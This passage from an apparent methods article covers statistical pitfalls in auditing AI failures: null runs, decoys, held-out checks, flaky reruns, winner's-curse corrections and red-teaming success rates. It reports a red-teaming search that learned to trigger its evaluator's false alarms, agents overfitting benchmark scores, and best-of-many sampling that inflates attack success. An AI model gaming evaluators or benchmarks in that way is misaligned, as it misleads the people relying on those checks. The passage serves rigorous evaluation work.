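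The other two sets came from public benchmarks. One had 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the other had 115 from LongBench v2, which tests reading of long documents. JANUS confirmed none of the 7 eligible conditions on MuSiQue and none of the 41 on LongBench v2. SliceLine still returned groups on both. The model's error rate in those groups was 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall.

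This contrast doesn't prove that SliceLine's groups were flukes, because SliceLine could combine properties that JANUS never tested together. But there is reason to doubt the LongBench group with a 93% error rate, which combined three properties, including a low density of names and similar phrases. In a separate analysis of 34 conditions, this density was the only one whose lift beat 95% of the decoys. Questions with a low density had more errors, but the difference shrank from 36 points to 5 on held-out data, as mentioned earlier. The original difference had a p-value of 0.008, which looks convincing for a single test. Among 34 conditions, though, about 0.28 should do that well by chance, so the Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have ruled out this finding even without held-out data.

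### False reports and missed patterns

Repantis and colleagues also tested JANUS with null runs. They kept the conditions fixed, shuffled the errors 50,000 times and counted how often the procedure reported anything. With the 41 conditions from LongBench v2, that frequency depended heavily on the number of decoys.

| Decoys | Null runs in which a condition passed the decoy bar | Null runs in which one also passed the held-out check |
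|---|---|---|
| 41 | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 22.6% | 8.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 3.7% |

With 100 decoys, a real condition that scores higher than every decoy passes automatically, because the estimated false share is zero. If 41 meaningless conditions and 100 decoys were all independent, one of the 41 would have the highest score overall 29% of the time. The published rate is somewhat lower, probably because the real conditions overlap and some scores tie. An auditor who uses decoys should therefore make many more of them than there are conditions. This takes very little extra work because it needs no new answers from the model.

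The held-out check removed most false findings. Across the three audits, between a quarter and just over a third of the null runs with a false discovery also produced a false confirmation. With 60 to 80 held-out questions, chance alone often produces the 10-point difference needed for confirmation.

JANUS also missed most moderate patterns. The team planted one real pattern in simulated data with the same sample sizes as the three audits and a 40% error rate outside the pattern. JANUS confirmed a 5-point difference in about 1% of simulations or fewer, and a 15-point difference in 4% to 10%. For the controlled audit, it confirmed a real 10-point difference in 3.3% of simulations and made a false confirmation in the same share of null runs. For LongBench v2, it confirmed a real 10-point difference in 1.5% of simulations but made a false confirmation in 8.5% of null runs. A lone confirmed condition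 there would have been weak evidence, and the absence of one is little evidence against moderate differences.

Standard tests did at least as well as JANUS. On the controlled questions, Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit selected the same six conditions as JANUS, while max-T at 5% selected three. Neither test selected anything on the public benchmarks. Benjamini–Hochberg selected something in 4.6% of the null runs for LongBench v2, while JANUS with 100 decoys did so in 23%. Repantis and colleagues therefore claim no advantage for decoys. When an auditor has a fixed list of yes/no conditions, exact p-values are easy to calculate, so there seems to be little reason to estimate them with decoys.

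### Why noise variables do not replace a null run

A null run would show what score noise variables could reach by themselves. The ozone simulation by Russell and colleagues did not show this, because the 100 noise variables they added competed with strong real drivers.

Noise variables must also resemble the real candidates. A bell-curve variable with a value for every day is a poor substitute for a condition that only 50 cases meet, because conditions met by few cases produce more extreme scores. Adding many noise variables also enlarges the search, which makes an extreme score more likely to occur by chance than in the original search.

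Decoys can show roughly where noise begins in a list that contains both real and false patterns. A null run can't, because it erases the real patterns along with the false ones. If the top five places go to real conditions and the next four to decoys, the auditor has a rough idea of where to stop reading. A single decoy is much less informative. Debelak included one, a shuffled copy of people's ages, in an analysis of census data, and the two tests in FairTree correctly ignored it. But a method with a false-alarm rate of 30% would also ignore a single decoy 70% of the time.

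Neither check reveals that a condition is harmless when it overlaps with a harmful one. In one of Debelak's simulations, an essay's topic affected the scoring errors and the writer's gender did not, but boys and girls tended to choose different topics. One of the FairTree tests detected a problem in every data set but identified the right feature in only 66% of them. Shuffling could not have revealed the mistake, because gender was in fact associated with larger errors. Shuffling would also fail to reveal that a judge wrongly flags polite refusals in Spanish. It breaks the link between Spanish and the judge's verdicts, so the link in the original data looks far too strong to be chance.

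### Other tests for slices and subgroups

Benjamini–Hochberg requires the full list of p-values, but in some searches the number of slices to be tested isn't known in advance. Chung and colleagues therefore used alpha-investing in Slice Finder. The search starts with a budget of false-alarm risk, spends some of it on each test, and earns some back whenever a test is significant. They chose to stake the whole budget on each test because they assumed that the slices tested early, which are large and simple to describe, are the most likely to be real. If that assumption is wrong, an early test that isn't significant can leave little or nothing for later tests.

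Alpha-investing limits the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of all findings. This ratio can be low even when the false discovery rate, the average share of an audit's findings that are false, is high. Suppose half of all audits report ten real conditions each and the other half report one false condition each. The ratio is 0.5 to 5.5, or 9%, but the false discovery rate is 50%. Slice Finder may not keep even the ratio within its limit, because it tests only slices whose measured difference is already large and doesn't count the slices it skips against its error budget. When there are no real patterns, it therefore tests the slices where chance produced the largest differences.

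A cleaner approach is to search one part of the data and test on another. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) look for groups in which a classifier is bad at ranking positive cases above negative ones. They compare each group found with 1,000 random sets of cases from the testing part, matched for size and for the balance of positives and negatives. The correction for multiple testing then has to cover only the groups the search returned, at most 100, not the far larger number it examined. They use the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule, which is valid however the groups overlap but is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg. For 100 groups, its thresholds are about a fifth of Benjamini–Hochberg's.

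A search without safeguards did badly on this test. On five data sets, its 25 worst groups by the most common ranking measure had average sizes of 22 to 29 cases, close to the minimum of 20, and only one of the 25 was significant. When the search also rewarded larger and more balanced groups, many more passed, including 77 of 100 on census data. On data sets with fewer than 2,500 cases to search, almost every group failed the test. Some of those groups may still have been real, because small data sets also leave little data for testing. The test is slightly too lenient, because Siegl and colleagues leave out the extra 1 in the p-value. A group that scores worse than all 1,000 random sets therefore gets a p-value of zero, which passes any correction. With 100 independent, meaningless groups, this would happen to at least one about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%.

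None of these methods gives a trustworthy failure rate for the condition that comes out worst. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, come closer by putting a margin of error around every group at once. They repeatedly resample the held-out data, measure how far each group's result moves from its original value, adjust for group size, and record the largest movement in each sample. The 95th percentile of these largest movements sets the margin for all the groups. An auditor can then pick the worst group after seeing the results and still state a lower bound on its failure rate with 95% confidence.

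The guarantee requires independent cases, a large sample, and groups with reasonably simple definitions. It would probably not cover an optimiser that can pick almost any subset of cases. In simulations, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time with 100 to 400 cases, and 88% to 91% with 1,600. Small groups get very wide margins. Each of the 200 conditions in the running example contains 0.5% of the inputs, below the 1% cut-off that Cherian and Candès use in their examples, so its margin would be almost three times as wide as its size alone requires. The large-sample theory is also less reliable for groups with one or two expected failures. Cherian and Candès prove a second result that is more useful for lists of conditions like these: in large samples, Benjamini–Hochberg works for pass-or-fail outcomes even when the groups overlap, provided the auditor knows the comparison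 rate in advance.

Two papers from 2026 replace the repeated sampling with a direct calculation. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, report that this is much faster and produces margins whose actual reliability is closer to the stated level. They also object that shuffling tests assume identical distributions across groups. This objection is sound for continuous scores, because two groups can have the same average error but a different spread. It matters little for independent pass-or-fail outcomes, because two groups with the same failure rate have the same distribution.

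Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a difference exceeds a tolerance set in advance, because a large enough sample makes even trivial differences statistically significant. They offer a strict test for declaring a violation and a more sensitive one for early warning, which allows more false alarms near the tolerance. An AI auditor could use the sensitive test to choose leads and the strict one before publishing a finding. For several groups, the strict test can be combined with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but the proof for this combination covers only groups that share no cases, which would exclude most lists of failure conditions.

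### Searches that react to results

Slice searches can use all of these checks because the log exists before the search begins. A red-teaming program, however, writes each prompt based on the results of earlier ones. Shuffling its finished log produces a history that could not have happened, in which the program follows up on prompts that produced no failure. Shuffling also leaves out the main source of bias, which is that chance results early in the search influence later prompts.

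*Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) studies this problem in settings such as clinical trials and online advertising, where an algorithm chooses each treatment based on earlier outcomes. One existing solution is to rerun the algorithm and give it the recorded outcomes in their original order. For red teaming, the auditor would restart the program and answer its first prompt with the first recorded verdict, its second with the second, and so on, regardless of what the prompts asked. If the wording had no effect on failure, the verdicts would have been the same for any prompts, so the original run should look like any of the reruns.

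This works only if the auditor can rerun the program and the program makes some choices at random. A program without randomness would write the same prompts every time, so the test could never detect anything. Nair and Janson's own method can handle such programs by weighting alternative histories according to how likely the algorithm was to produce them. But an auditor may be unable to get those probabilities for prompts written by a commercial language model.

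It would be simpler to run the search with failures assigned at random. The real assistant could still answer each prompt, so that the program has realistic replies to read, but a weighted coin would replace the judge. Suppose a tool like ProbeLLM asks 1,000 questions and the coin marks 2% of the replies as failures. Every weakness the tool named would be false, because the roughly 20 failures would be random. The auditor could then count the false weaknesses and see how high their failure rates appear. Applying either this idea or the previous one to red teaming is an inference from the statistical work, not an established method.

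In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, a coin fixed at the starting failure rate of 3.7% would show whether luck alone could produce the later rise. A coin whose rate followed the recorded rise would be much less useful. The program's later prompts may resemble one another in any run, so if later prompts also fail more often, any wording the program has drifted towards will seem to cause failures. Replaying the recorded verdicts has the same weakness and could miss even an effect as strong as that of the word "invisible".

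The other obstacle is compute. Shuffling a log takes almost none, but each null run of a live search takes about as many model calls as the original. Because the p-value counts the real run as one of the possible arrangements, it can't fall below 17% with five null runs, and an auditor needs at least 19 to reach 5%.

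## What kind of repetition confirms a failure condition?

A null run shows how bad a condition a search can find by luck, but not how often the leaflet assistant will get doses wrong in future questions about leaflets with two or more tables. To learn that, the auditor has to measure again, and what the second measurement can show depends on what changes from the first.

| What the auditor repeats | What it can show | What it leaves open |
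|---|---|---|
| The search, on the same data | Whether the search settles on the same conditions | Whether luck put the failures there |
| The same input | Whether that input fails reliably | Whether similar inputs fail |
| The test, on fresh inputs that fit the condition | Whether the condition has a raised failure rate, and how high | Whether other systems share the weakness |
| The test, on another model or version | Whether the weakness is shared or persists | Whether the first model's rate was right |
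| The count, in real use | How often the failure reaches users | What causes it |

### Searching the same data again

If a search makes some choices at random, running it from several starting points shows whether it ran long enough to converge. A search without random choices gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. Neither kind of repetition tests whether a pattern in the log arose by chance. If nine failures fell by chance among the leaflets with two or more tables, those nine will still be in the log when a second search or a different tool is run on it.

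Agreement among the top results has the same weakness. Suppose the worst five conditions are two or more tables, more than five pages, a dosing chart, several tablet strengths and small print. These features tend to occur together, so the same nine failures could have put all five on the list. In that case, the five conditions would not be separate evidence that complicated leaflets confuse the assistant. The auditor can check by listing the failed questions behind each condition. If the lists are nearly identical, the five conditions should be counted as one finding.

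Cross-validation scores each candidate on cases left out of the fitting, so it does not solve this problem for a condition with nothing to fit. In the example of the 200 conditions with 50 inputs each and a true failure rate of 2%, suppose the auditor divides each condition's inputs into ten equal parts, calculates the failure rate on each part and averages the ten rates. That average equals the failure rate over all 50 inputs, so the condition with the worst cross-validated rate is also the one with the worst ordinary rate, about 9%.

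Cross-validation helps when there is something to fit, such as the cut-off for the number of tables. But once the search uses scores on the left-out cases to choose between conditions, those cases are no longer held out, as in the ozone study.

Nested cross-validation corrects this by repeating the whole search with each part of the data left out in turn. In the example, each left-out part has five inputs for the chosen condition, so ten rounds cover 50 inputs, with one failure on average, which is the correct rate of 2%. But the search may pick a different condition each time, so the result is an average over the conditions it picks, not an estimate for the one named in the report.

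To measure the named condition, an auditor can set aside some cases until the search is over, then freeze the condition's wording, test it once on those cases and publish the result. This leaves less data for the search.

### Repeating the same input

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails on a question once may not fail on it again. Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail on the same code.

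If an input fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) applies this formula to tests of a quantum-computing library. A failure that occurs in 1 run out of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 runs and a 63% chance in 1,000. The study recommends few reruns for routine checks and many for tests with a history of flakiness.

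Whether a failure recurs can also depend on the computer. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 137 tests that an earlier study had labelled flaky. On different hardware, only 62 (45%) gave varying results again, and 61 of the others passed every run, with up to 100 runs each. An auditor who can't reproduce a failure therefore shouldn't assume the original report was wrong.

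Reruns improve the estimate of a failure rate only if results vary from run to run. Suppose a condition has a true failure rate of 10%. Every question might fail one time in ten, or one question in ten might fail every time. Asking ten questions ten times each gives 100 useful observations in the first case, but only ten in the second, because the later runs repeat the first result for each question.

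In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters answer 1,001 law questions ten times under each of five set-ups. For 88% of question and set-up combinations, the ten answers were all correct or all wrong. On such a task, an auditor learns far more from 100 different questions than from ten questions asked ten times. AI agents that take many steps probably vary more between runs.

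The auditor should rerun successes as well as failures. Rerunning only the nine questions about leaflets with tables that the assistant got wrong, and dropping the failures that don't recur, can only lower the failure rate. The assistant might also fail on a second try at some of the 51 questions it got right.

Driving simulators can be very flaky, because their physics, timing and graphics may differ between runs of the same scene. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and the researchers discarded them. More recent figures are much higher. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios run in the simulator CARLA were potentially flaky. *Delta Debugging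 for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites another in which soft flakiness, where the measurements vary, affected 4% to 68% of tests, and hard flakiness, where the verdict itself changes, reached 74% in some set-ups.

These figures count scenarios whose results vary between runs, not the share of failing scenarios that pass when rerun. Suppose 5 scenarios out of 100 always fail, 30 fail half the time and 65 always pass. Running each scenario once produces about 20 failures, of which 7 or 8 would pass the next time. A search that relies on single runs would treat all 20 the same way.

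Valle and colleagues shorten failing inputs so that engineers have less to inspect when they look for the cause. Their programs remove parts of a failing input and check, with repeated runs where necessary, that the same failure still occurs. In tests on a lift controller, a mobile robot and a robot arm, the shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. A shortened input is therefore a good test case for engineers, but its failure rate can't be used as an estimate for the original condition.

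### Fresh inputs that fit the description

To confirm a failure condition, the auditor writes it down, collects new cases that fit it without knowing whether the system fails on them, and counts the failures. Writing the condition down matters because a search tool may return only a set of cases, while a report describes them in a sentence.

The 2023 study by Johnson and colleagues tested such sentences, which students wrote to describe groups of badly handled photographs. Only 51% of the testable descriptions named a group on which the model was clearly worse, and for the search tool PlaneSpot the share was 49%. Descriptions that fitted most of a group were no more likely to hold. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the descriptions held, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the two search tools. Three students described each group, and for 75% of those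 tools' groups they did not all describe the same thing. Two auditors could therefore start from the same search result and test different conditions.

The way an auditor collects fresh inputs also affects the result. Johnson and colleagues used a program to rank photographs by how well they matched each description, then checked by hand which ones fitted. The program favoured clear, typical views. The model being tested recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. To allow for this, the team compared each group with another sample ranked in the same way. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model's measured accuracy on photographs that fitted the descriptions fell from 47% to 30% when the team used a different ranking method.

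These photographs came from the same pool that the tools had searched, so they may include some that the tools had picked because they were misclassified. The true share of correct descriptions may therefore be below 51%.

Rare conditions make fresh cases hard to find. Johnson and colleagues could not find 15 fitting photographs for 44 of their 180 descriptions. The leaflet company has 1,000 untouched questions, but only about 15 of them will concern leaflets with two or more tables. If the true failure rate were 10%, the company would still have a 21% chance of seeing no failures in those 15. The company should instead pick 100 new leaflets with two or more tables at random and ask one question about each. Ten questions about each of ten leaflets would be a weaker test, because one confusing leaflet could cause several failures.

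Suppose the failure rate elsewhere is 2%, and the auditor decides beforehand to confirm a condition if at least 6 of 100 fresh inputs fail.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average measured rate when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 94% | 10.3% |

The fresh test rejects a harmless condition 98.5% of the time, however bad that condition looked in the search. It also detects real problems much more often than the search data alone, because it uses twice as many inputs and tests only one candidate. In the search, with 50 inputs, a condition with a true failure rate of 10% passed the max-T threshold only 23% of the time, because the threshold had to account for 200 candidates.

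Testing several conditions brings back some of the selection bias. If the auditor tests ten harmless conditions, there is a 14% chance that at least one is wrongly confirmed. Requiring at least seven failures reduces this chance to 4%, and a condition with a true failure rate of 10% is still confirmed 88% of the time.

The last column of the table shows a smaller winner's curse. If the auditor publishes only the conditions that pass, those with a true rate of 5% will appear to have a rate of about 7%. Publishing the fresh result for every condition tested avoids this, but fresh inputs do not remove a judge's systematic errors.

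### Choosing from a shortlist

Searches often end with several finalists. If the auditor uses fresh data to pick one, those data become part of the search. Zhang and colleagues designed a method called SIREN for cases where the finalists are different set-ups of a language model.

SIREN starts after the search has finished and the shortlist is frozen. It takes a separate pool of questions and splits it at random into two halves. The scores on one half determine how much weight each finalist gets, and the other half measures how well the weighted finalists do. SIREN repeats this with ten splits and averages the results. The weights are

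weight of finalist k = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where sₖ is the finalist's accuracy on the first half, between 0 and 1, the sum runs over all finalists, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best ones.

The team used gradual weights because two nearly equal finalists can swap places from one split to the next, and the usual uncertainty calculation doesn't account for this. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with gradual weights.

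SIREN calculates the uncertainty from how much each question contributes to the estimate. A question contributes directly when it is in the half that measures performance, and indirectly when it is in the half that sets the weights. A bootstrap then multiplies these contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and records how much the estimate changes, without rerunning the search.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using 11 models, two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 comparisons. On average, the winner's score on the evaluation pool was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. In 109 of the comparisons, the winner's score correctly indicated whether tuning had helped, while SIREN was correct in 167.

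These results make the winner's score look much worse than it was. The reference value was the expected score under SIREN's weights, which hardly favour better finalists at the setting used (τ = 1). If one of ten finalists has an accuracy of 40% and the other nine have 30%, the best gets a weight of 10.9% and the others get 9.9% each. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a good finalist should score above it.

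An appendix gives a fairer comparison by measuring each method's error against the quantity that method is meant to estimate. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both led to the right verdict in 165 of 176 comparisons. With at most ten finalists and more than 1,100 questions, there was little winner's curse left to correct.

The correction matters more with longer lists. In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 questions, an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time, while SIREN's interval did 94% of the time. In another simulation of two equally good systems, the one with 50 candidates had a higher winning score than the one with 3 in 94% of trials. Similarly, an auditor who tests more conditions on one AI system than on another could make the first look less safe.

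SIREN's guarantee covers only the step after the search. It requires a fixed shortlist, a large pool of independent questions and weights that change smoothly with the scores. It does not cover how the results might differ if the search ran again, and SIREN leaves fully open-ended search to future work. The guarantee also doesn't transfer directly to failure conditions, which cover different inputs and may produce very few failures. A weighted average over the shortlist is not the failure rate of the one condition a report names. An auditor can still copy the design by freezing the shortlist, choosing a condition on one part of the fresh data and measuring its failure rate on another.

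Anthropic used a similar division in a larger experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. For each kind, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. They could not see a further benchmark, and the final test was a set of audits with Petri.

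The agents' top-ranked method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds. This was a fair test because the hidden benchmark had not affected the ranking. The team then chose the leading method with the highest score on the hidden benchmark for further testing. As they acknowledge, this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice and left Petri as the test. The chosen methods also beat the original models in nearly all the Petri comparisons.

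Chen and colleagues' agents can overfit a benchmark without seeing its questions, because they see the scores, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. The team argues that hiding the questions prevents overfitting, but concedes elsewhere that the score of the best of roughly 150 methods is biased upwards. Optimising for several benchmarks at once does seem to help, since methods tuned on only one did not generalise.

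### Other models, other simulators and real use

In the ozone study, Charlotte provided new weather data on the same question. Testing a second AI model on the same 4,000 leaflet questions changes the system but reuses the inputs. If the answer key is wrong for some of the questions about tables, both models will appear to fail on them. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania and colleagues found with image classifiers. The second model therefore needs to be tested on new questions to provide a check comparable to the Charlotte data.

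Disagreement also means something different for assistants than for cities. Ozone follows the same chemistry in Atlanta and Charlotte, so failing to find a cause in Charlotte would raise some doubt about it in Atlanta. But the first assistant may get 15% of the doses wrong even if a second reads tables perfectly. Testing the second assistant helps assess the broader claim that tables are difficult for assistants in general.

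Testing a new version of the same assistant shows whether the problem persists. If the developer trained it on the reported failures, the auditor needs new leaflets, because the assistant may have learned only the old answers. Chen and colleagues found that their chosen training methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is good evidence that the methods transfer but doesn't correct the inflated scores from the original search.

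For driving software, repeating a failed test in a second simulator can reveal that the first simulator caused the failure. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe a test on a 70-metre road with three bends, where the car left its lane in two simulators but not in the third. They call a failure valid if it occurs in all three.

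On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator were valid. Running separate searches in two simulators and combining the results raised this to 65%. Sorokin and colleagues' method, which runs each scene in two simulators during the search and favours scenes on which they agree, raised it to 70%. Because the search already favours agreement between those two, only the third simulator provides a new test. All three could also share unrealistic assumptions about real roads.

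Real use provides the only direct evidence of how often a failure reaches people, but collecting it is slow. If 1.5% of users' questions concern leaflets with two or more tables, the company would need about 6,700 questions to collect 100 about such leaflets, and somebody would have to check the answers. A company that suspects tenfold overdoses should not wait for users to confirm them. It can use its logs to estimate the share of questions that concern such leaflets, then multiply that share by the failure rate from the fresh test. At a failure rate of 10%, this gives 1.5 dangerous answers per 1,000 questions.

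### Corrections without fresh data

If an auditor can't collect fresh data, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model, the remaining option is to correct the search result for selection bias. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares corrections for companies that test several versions of something and adopt the best.

A search can overstate a failure rate in two senses. Suppose it names a condition with a measured failure rate of 15% and a true rate of 9%, while the worst condition has a true rate of 11%. The *selective* winner's curse is the measured rate minus the named condition's true rate, or 6 points. The *global* winner's curse is the measured rate minus the worst condition's true rate, or 4 points. The 2-point difference is the *regret*, the amount by which the worst condition's true rate exceeds the named condition's. A failure report usually needs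 to correct the selective winner's curse, because it gives a rate for the condition it names.

No correction worked best in every case. When the versions were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. Cross-fitting chooses a winner on one part of the data, measures it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. When the difference between versions was small (0.2 standard deviations), cross-fitting also worked best for the selective curse, but a bootstrap correction was better for the global curse. When the difference was large (0.8 standard deviations), the uncorrected figure had the least bias.

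Cross-fitting can overcorrect for selection bias because it makes each choice using only part of the data. Even if one condition is clearly the worst in the full data, a search of half the data may select a milder one, which lowers the average.

The bootstrap correction draws new samples from the search data, picks the highest-scoring condition in each, and measures how far that condition's new score exceeds its score in the original data. It then subtracts the average excess from the original top score. If all the conditions are equally bad and the noise is normally distributed, this removes only about 71% of the bias. The resampled scores contain equal amounts of noise from the original data and from the resampling, but the excess measures only the resampling noise.

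A third approach, *shrinkage*, moves each observed rate towards the average:

corrected rate = average rate + h² × (observed rate − average rate)

h² is again the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences. In the earlier example with an average failure rate of 40%, shrinkage would reduce the worst condition's 73% to about 62%, which is roughly right. But shrinkage works badly when one condition stands out from many harmless ones. Suppose 199 conditions have a true failure rate of 2% and one has a true rate of 20%, with 50 inputs each. Then h² is only about 0.28. If the bad condition fails on 10 of its 50 inputs, exactly its true rate, shrinkage reduces its estimated rate from 20% to 7%.

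Corrections also make estimates noisier. Berman and colleagues warn that after a correction, a company may be unable to tell whether the winner beats its existing version. Their proposed method for calculating confidence intervals was reliable in all their simulations, but none of those simulations involved hundreds of conditions with a few failures each.

An auditor therefore needs to know roughly how much the conditions differ before choosing a correction, but the search data give a poor estimate of this when failures are rare. Publishing both the measured and corrected rates, along with the correction method, would be safer than presenting the corrected rate alone as the truth.

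## What changes when the search writes its own prompts?

A condition describes many possible inputs, so an auditor can test it on fresh ones. An automated red-teaming program instead finds particular prompts, writing each one based on the results of earlier ones. Its headline figure is usually an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals for which the program got an output that the judge counts as a failure. A goal is something the AI system should refuse to help with, such as writing a phishing email. The program may make many attempts at each goal, so the rate is not the share of attempts that succeed.

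### What the rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability and ask when two such estimates are comparable. The probability depends on four choices:

- The *goals* are the harmful requests that the test covers.
- The *distribution* over goals sets how much each kind of request counts. Requests that real users send may give a very different rate from requests that researchers made up.
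- The *judge* stands in for the real standard of harm, such as a company's policy as an expert would apply it.
- The *combining rule* turns the results of several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

A poor choice of goals can make the success rate meaningless. One large comparison of attack methods included ten requests about political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's usage policy, and it reported success rates above 80% for them on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the requests against the policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something, and a model that answers such questions isn't necessarily unsafe.

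### One attempt or 392

The rule for combining attempts can completely change the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, the formula engineers use for flaky tests.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
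| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

The odd number in the last column comes from a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023. One method succeeded 89% of the time and the other 31%, and the researchers concluded that the first was more effective. But the first method collected 392 replies for each goal and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the other had only one reply to submit. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

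They then measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 under 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and collected 49 replies for each request and setting. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the replies became more random.

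The average success rate and the share of requests that succeed at least once can diverge because only the second depends on how success is spread over the requests. If half of the requests succeed 40% of the time and the rest never do, the average is 20%, and half of the requests succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the average is still 20%, but almost all requests succeed at least once. In the experiment, more randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from practically zero to a small chance, which is enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

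Repetition alone can therefore rival a sophisticated attack. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified requests to the 7-billion-parameter version 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on that model with about as many attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. The model is also old, and current ones may be much harder to break this way. But anyone who reports the best of 50 attempts should also report what 50 plain repetitions achieve.

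### How a judge's mistakes become findings

All of this assumes a perfect judge. With an imperfect one, the expected result for single attempts is

observed rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a system gives a harmful output 0.1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful outputs is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flagged outputs are harmless. Fresh prompts scored by the same judge would give about 1.1% again, so the auditor might think they had confirmed the result.

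Counting only the best of many attempts makes the judge's errors a much bigger problem. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, a program that collects 392 replies for each goal will get at least one flag for 98% of goals, even from a system that never fails. Real mistakes tend to cluster in certain kinds of reply, so fewer goals would be wrongly flagged, but an adaptive search can learn to elicit those kinds of reply.

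*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system whose evaluator began to classify safe replies as unsafe. The search then favoured the prompts that triggered these mistakes. The evaluator had scored each reply separately, so its developers replaced it with a judge that compares replies, which was harder to exploit.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful during attacks on four open models. By the published counts, they considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The article prints 78% next to that count, but 22% fits better with its observation that higher harm ratings were less common.

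Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so they were poor at checking the outputs a search would report. They might do better on ordinary output, because the selection had removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

The mistakes also changed which attack looked best. On one small model, a method that could sample up to 10,000 replies per request had the highest success rate at first, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people considered harmful. This correction suits a search that stops at the first flagged output. If a search instead collects ten flagged outputs for one goal, each with an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged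 outputs per goal.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Because it raises more false alarms on one system and misses more failures on the other, the observed rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite an attack on two older Claude models that succeeded 24% and 40% of the time when scored by a set of rules, but 64% and 36% when scored by a language model.

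### Correcting and checking the judge

An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

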